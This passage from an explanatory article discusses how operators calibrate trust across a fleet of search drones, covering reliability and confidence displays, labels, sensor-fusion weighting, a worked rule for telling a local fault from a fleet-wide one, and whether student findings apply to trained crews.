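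De Visser and colleagues also tested two remedies: feedback on the drones' performance, which they call transparency feedback, and scenario-based training. They report that participants who had both came closest to the best checking rates and response times. In their summary, they give no figures for this result and don't say how much pull-down remained. The result at least suggests that such information should come with practice in using it, which fits Geels and colleagues' results with gauges.

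#### What a reliability figure should include

Researchers know each drone's true reliability in an experiment, but in the field somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate is more precise when it is based on more calls. If a drone has made 19 correct calls out of 20, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If it has made 1,900 out of 2,000, the range is about 94% to 96%. Both drones would be rated 95%, so a display could show the number of calls beside the percentage to help the operator tell them apart.

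The operator also needs to know what conditions the figure comes from. A drone that is 95% reliable over farmland at noon may do much worse over rocks at dusk, and an operator who trusts the single number would keep accepting the drone's calls there. Separate figures for a few conditions would avoid this, though each would be based on fewer calls.

Shaw's students got feedback after every response, but an operator on a real mission learns whether a call was right only if somebody later checks it, and has no reason to recheck a call they accepted. If they check only the suspect drone, they gather no new evidence about the good ones. Checking a small random sample of calls from every drone would keep their reliability figures up to date.

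### Showing how sure the drone is of each call

A drone that is 70% reliable overall may be very accurate on open ground and close to guessing among rocks. Suppose the northern drone is right 90% of the time on half its calls and 50% of the time on the other half, and a display shows which half each call belongs to. The operator can accept the first half and check the second, and will be correct on (90 + 82) / 2 = 86% of the northern calls, spending an average of 6 seconds on each. For the whole fleet, accuracy rises from 91.8% to 92.8% and the time for four calls falls from 16 seconds to 12.

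People respond to displays of an aid's confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, a 2009 conference paper, Spain and Bliss asked 41 students to find a target in simulated radar images shown for one second each. An aid then either suggested a target with a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%, shown as a number and a coloured bar, or gave no advice. Each confidence level exactly matched the share of its trials in which a target was present.

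With clear images, students reported a target on about 18 of 24 trials when the aid was 75% confident, 12 or 13 at 50% and 8 at 25%. They also reported more targets that weren't there as the aid's confidence rose. With clear images, the false-alarm rate was 63% at the highest confidence and 36% with no aid. Spain and Bliss say this resembles automation bias, in which people let the aid replace their own judgement.

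The students may instead have followed the display too little. When a target is present three times out of four, it is sensible to report one in doubtful cases, even though this produces false alarms. The published averages imply that students were right on about 70% of the clear images at 75% confidence, while reporting a target every time would have made them right on 75%. Students in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment also gave good cues too little weight.

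A confidence display can also lose its value when the operator is busy. Wickens and Colcombe compared a simple alert with one that added a middle level, shown by an amber border or the words "traffic traffic", for aircraft whose course was hard to judge. Across both experiments, the extra level did not help pilots. In the first, with 12 pilots, the three-level alert sped up responses when steering was easy but slowed them when it was hard. The simple alert had a slight advantage because the three-level version was a little worse at telling conflicts from safe passages.

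Neither study used several aids, so neither shows whether a confidence display stops distrust from spreading. If operators mix up the drones' records, the display should help, because they see the relevant figure with each call and don't have to remember it. But the display can mislead them when a faulty sensor reports high confidence. If the northern drone shows 90% on everything, operators become more likely to accept its mistakes.

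### Changing the label, or switching the drone's judgement off

Giving each drone its own appearance or voice is easy, but the experiments with repainted drones, smart-home voices and fighter pilots found little evidence that it helps. Dolan's (2024) PsyPost article, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, quotes Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, who thought the scenario may have given pilots too little reason to use the differences between the drones.

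Labels that describe an aid's ability can affect people's decisions, even when the labels are false. Spain and Bliss told some students that their aid was an advanced detector with excellent test scores and others that it was obsolete, although the two performed identically. With poor images and 75% confidence, students with the "advanced" aid reported a target on about 20 of 24 trials and the others on about 18. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 3 trials. The label made no difference with clear images, when students could judge for themselves.

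This suggests that marking the northern drone as unreliable would make the operator rely less on its calls, mostly where the operator can't see well enough to judge. A wrong or outdated label would have the same effect. If technicians repair the drone but nobody changes the label, the operator has little reason to test it, because they no longer accept its calls and its record never improves.

Grounding the drone removes its errors but leaves its sector unsearched. It is often better to switch off its automatic calls and keep the camera. The operator then judges the northern video unaided, at 82% accuracy and 10 seconds a place, and accepts the other drones' calls. This gives the same 91.8% and 16 seconds as the best policy in the table, and the operator doesn't have to remember which drone is bad. The arrangement resembles the manual switches in the pasteurisation plant, but nobody seems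 to have tested whether it reduces pull-down in drone fleets.

Software can also weight the data before the operator sees it. *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed* (2025) describes aircraft that combine their sensor data and estimate how far to trust each source. The method uses a hidden Markov model to infer each agent's trustworthiness, which can't be observed directly, from a sequence of observations. Data from reliable agents then count for more. In case studies with simulated aircraft under attack, the method improved surveillance and detected malicious agents.

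This kind of weighting needs overlapping views, so it can't compare drones over separate sectors. It could also fail if most of the fleet shared a fault, because a correct drone might then look untrustworthy.

*Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* reports that training in a virtual-reality simulation significantly reduced errors and response times among crews working with autonomous aircraft, while their sense of workload fell about equally with and without the training. However, crews that perform better aren't necessarily better at judging how far to trust each aircraft. In *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, interviews with six drone operators suggest that past experience is important for trust, and the paper's recommendations include training that gives operators relevant experience. For a mixed fleet, that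 would mean practising with a fault in only one drone and with a fault that affects all of them.

### When separate trust is the mistake

Most of these remedies encourage the operator to judge each drone separately, which is dangerous if the drones share a cause of failure. Suppose the invented fleet runs the same software and low sun makes every drone misread shadows, so that the accuracy of the three good drones also drops to 70%. An operator who still accepts their calls and checks only the fourth drone is correct on (70 + 70 + 70 + 82) / 4 = 73% of calls, whereas checking every drone would give 82%. The mistake lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points, almost as much as checking every drone does when only one is faulty.

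The operator therefore has to weigh the two mistakes. If *p* is the probability of a fleet-wide fault, a good drone's expected accuracy is (95 − 25*p*)%, which drops below the operator's 82% when *p* exceeds 0.52. Ignoring the time that checking takes, the operator should keep accepting the good drones' calls until a shared fault is slightly more likely than not. If checking is slow, that threshold should be somewhat higher.

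Checking everything helps only if the shared cause does not also impair the operator. Fog, for example, also degrades the video that people look at. If the operator's accuracy falls to 65%, accepting calls from drones that are 70% accurate is better than checking them, and the sensible response may be to postpone the search or use another kind of sensor.

#### A rule for deciding whether the fault is shared

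The operator can find out whether the fault is shared by checking some of the good drones' calls against a dependable source, such as a low pass by another aircraft. The operator's own glance is a weak test. Someone who is right 82% of the time will disagree with 21% of the calls from a drone that is 95% accurate and 37% of the calls from one that is 70% accurate, so telling the two apart by glance takes about five times as many calls as it does with a dependable source.

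As in the earlier Bayesian example, each confirmed error multiplies the odds of a fault by six and each confirmed success reduces them by about a quarter. The table gives the probability that the fault is fleet-wide after the operator checks 12 calls, four from each good drone. It assumes that a shared fault lowers the reliability of all three to 70%.

| Errors in 12 confirmed calls | If a shared fault seemed as likely as not | If a shared fault seemed unlikely (10%) |
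|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | under 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 63% | 16% |
| 3 | 93% | 61% |

Combined with the 52% threshold, this gives a simple procedure:

1. Find out what the faulty drone's errors have in common, such as shadows, a time of day or a recent software update.
2. List the other drones that share this condition. If there are none, treat the fault as local and keep accepting the others' calls.
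3. Confirm four calls from each drone on the list, choosing calls made under the same condition.
4. If the drones have the same software or face the same weather, start checking every call after two errors. If a shared cause seems unlikely, wait for three.
5. Repeat the test when the light, the terrain or the software changes.

With the limit at two errors, the operator would wrongly suspect a healthy fleet about 12% of the time and overlook a real shared fault about 9% of the time. Confirming more calls would reduce both mistakes. The operator should also note which drones made the errors. If all three errors come from one drone, a second local fault is a better explanation than a shared one, because with four calls from each drone, three errors would all fall on the same drone by chance only about 5% of the time.

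Swapping drones can be quicker. The operator can send a good drone over the rocks where the northern drone failed. If it makes the same mistakes, the cause is probably the software or the scene, and every similar drone will have trouble there. If it reads the rocks correctly, the likely cause is the northern drone's own camera or settings.

The rule uses invented reliabilities, which a real team would have to replace with its own. It also treats a shared fault as all or nothing, whereas low sun might reduce one drone to 90% and another to 75%. Nobody has tested whether operators can follow such a procedure under time pressure. Software could count the errors and alert the operator when they pass the limit.

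### Do results from students apply to trained crews?

The evidence from trained people is limited. Dolan reports that 13 experienced fighter pilots completed the drone-swarm study, fewer than the 16 that Mator and Piper had planned. With 13 people, such a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, which is more than twice the size of Ross's pull-down for similar robots. The pilots did rate the unreliable drone as more demanding to work with. Lyons says researchers need to replicate the result with other people and in other settings.

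Other studies don't clearly show that trained users are better judges of reliability. The 17 Army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study used their automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. In another study, 22 operators of uncrewed aircraft worked with a hypothetical target identification system of high or low reliability, and the difference in reliability had a smaller effect than the researchers had predicted. The results also suggested that the effect of trust depended on how tired the operators were, and students in an hour-long experiment are rarely as tired as a crew at the end of a night shift.

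Remedies for lost trust may also not work equally well for different groups of users. In an online experiment, run once with civilians and once with military participants, an artificial team member gave one piece of wrong advice halfway through a simulated house search. Both groups trusted it more when it stated its uncertainty. But only civilians lost less trust after the wrong advice if it had come with a statement of uncertainty, and only civilians regained more trust after an apology.

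Some of the student findings should still apply to trained crews, because they depend on what people can know. A crew with no information about each drone's record can't tell a 95% reliable drone from a 70% reliable one after a handful of calls, however many hours the crew has flown. The size of the pull-down is much less certain to transfer, because trained crews follow procedures, may know which systems share parts, and face consequences for unchecked errors that students don't.

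Official work in the United States has so far concentrated on measuring trust. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, which the Defense Department set up in 2023. As part of that effort, an Army laboratory is tasked with developing standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in weapons that use AI. These standards could be useful for mixed fleets if they require a separate trust score for each vehicle.
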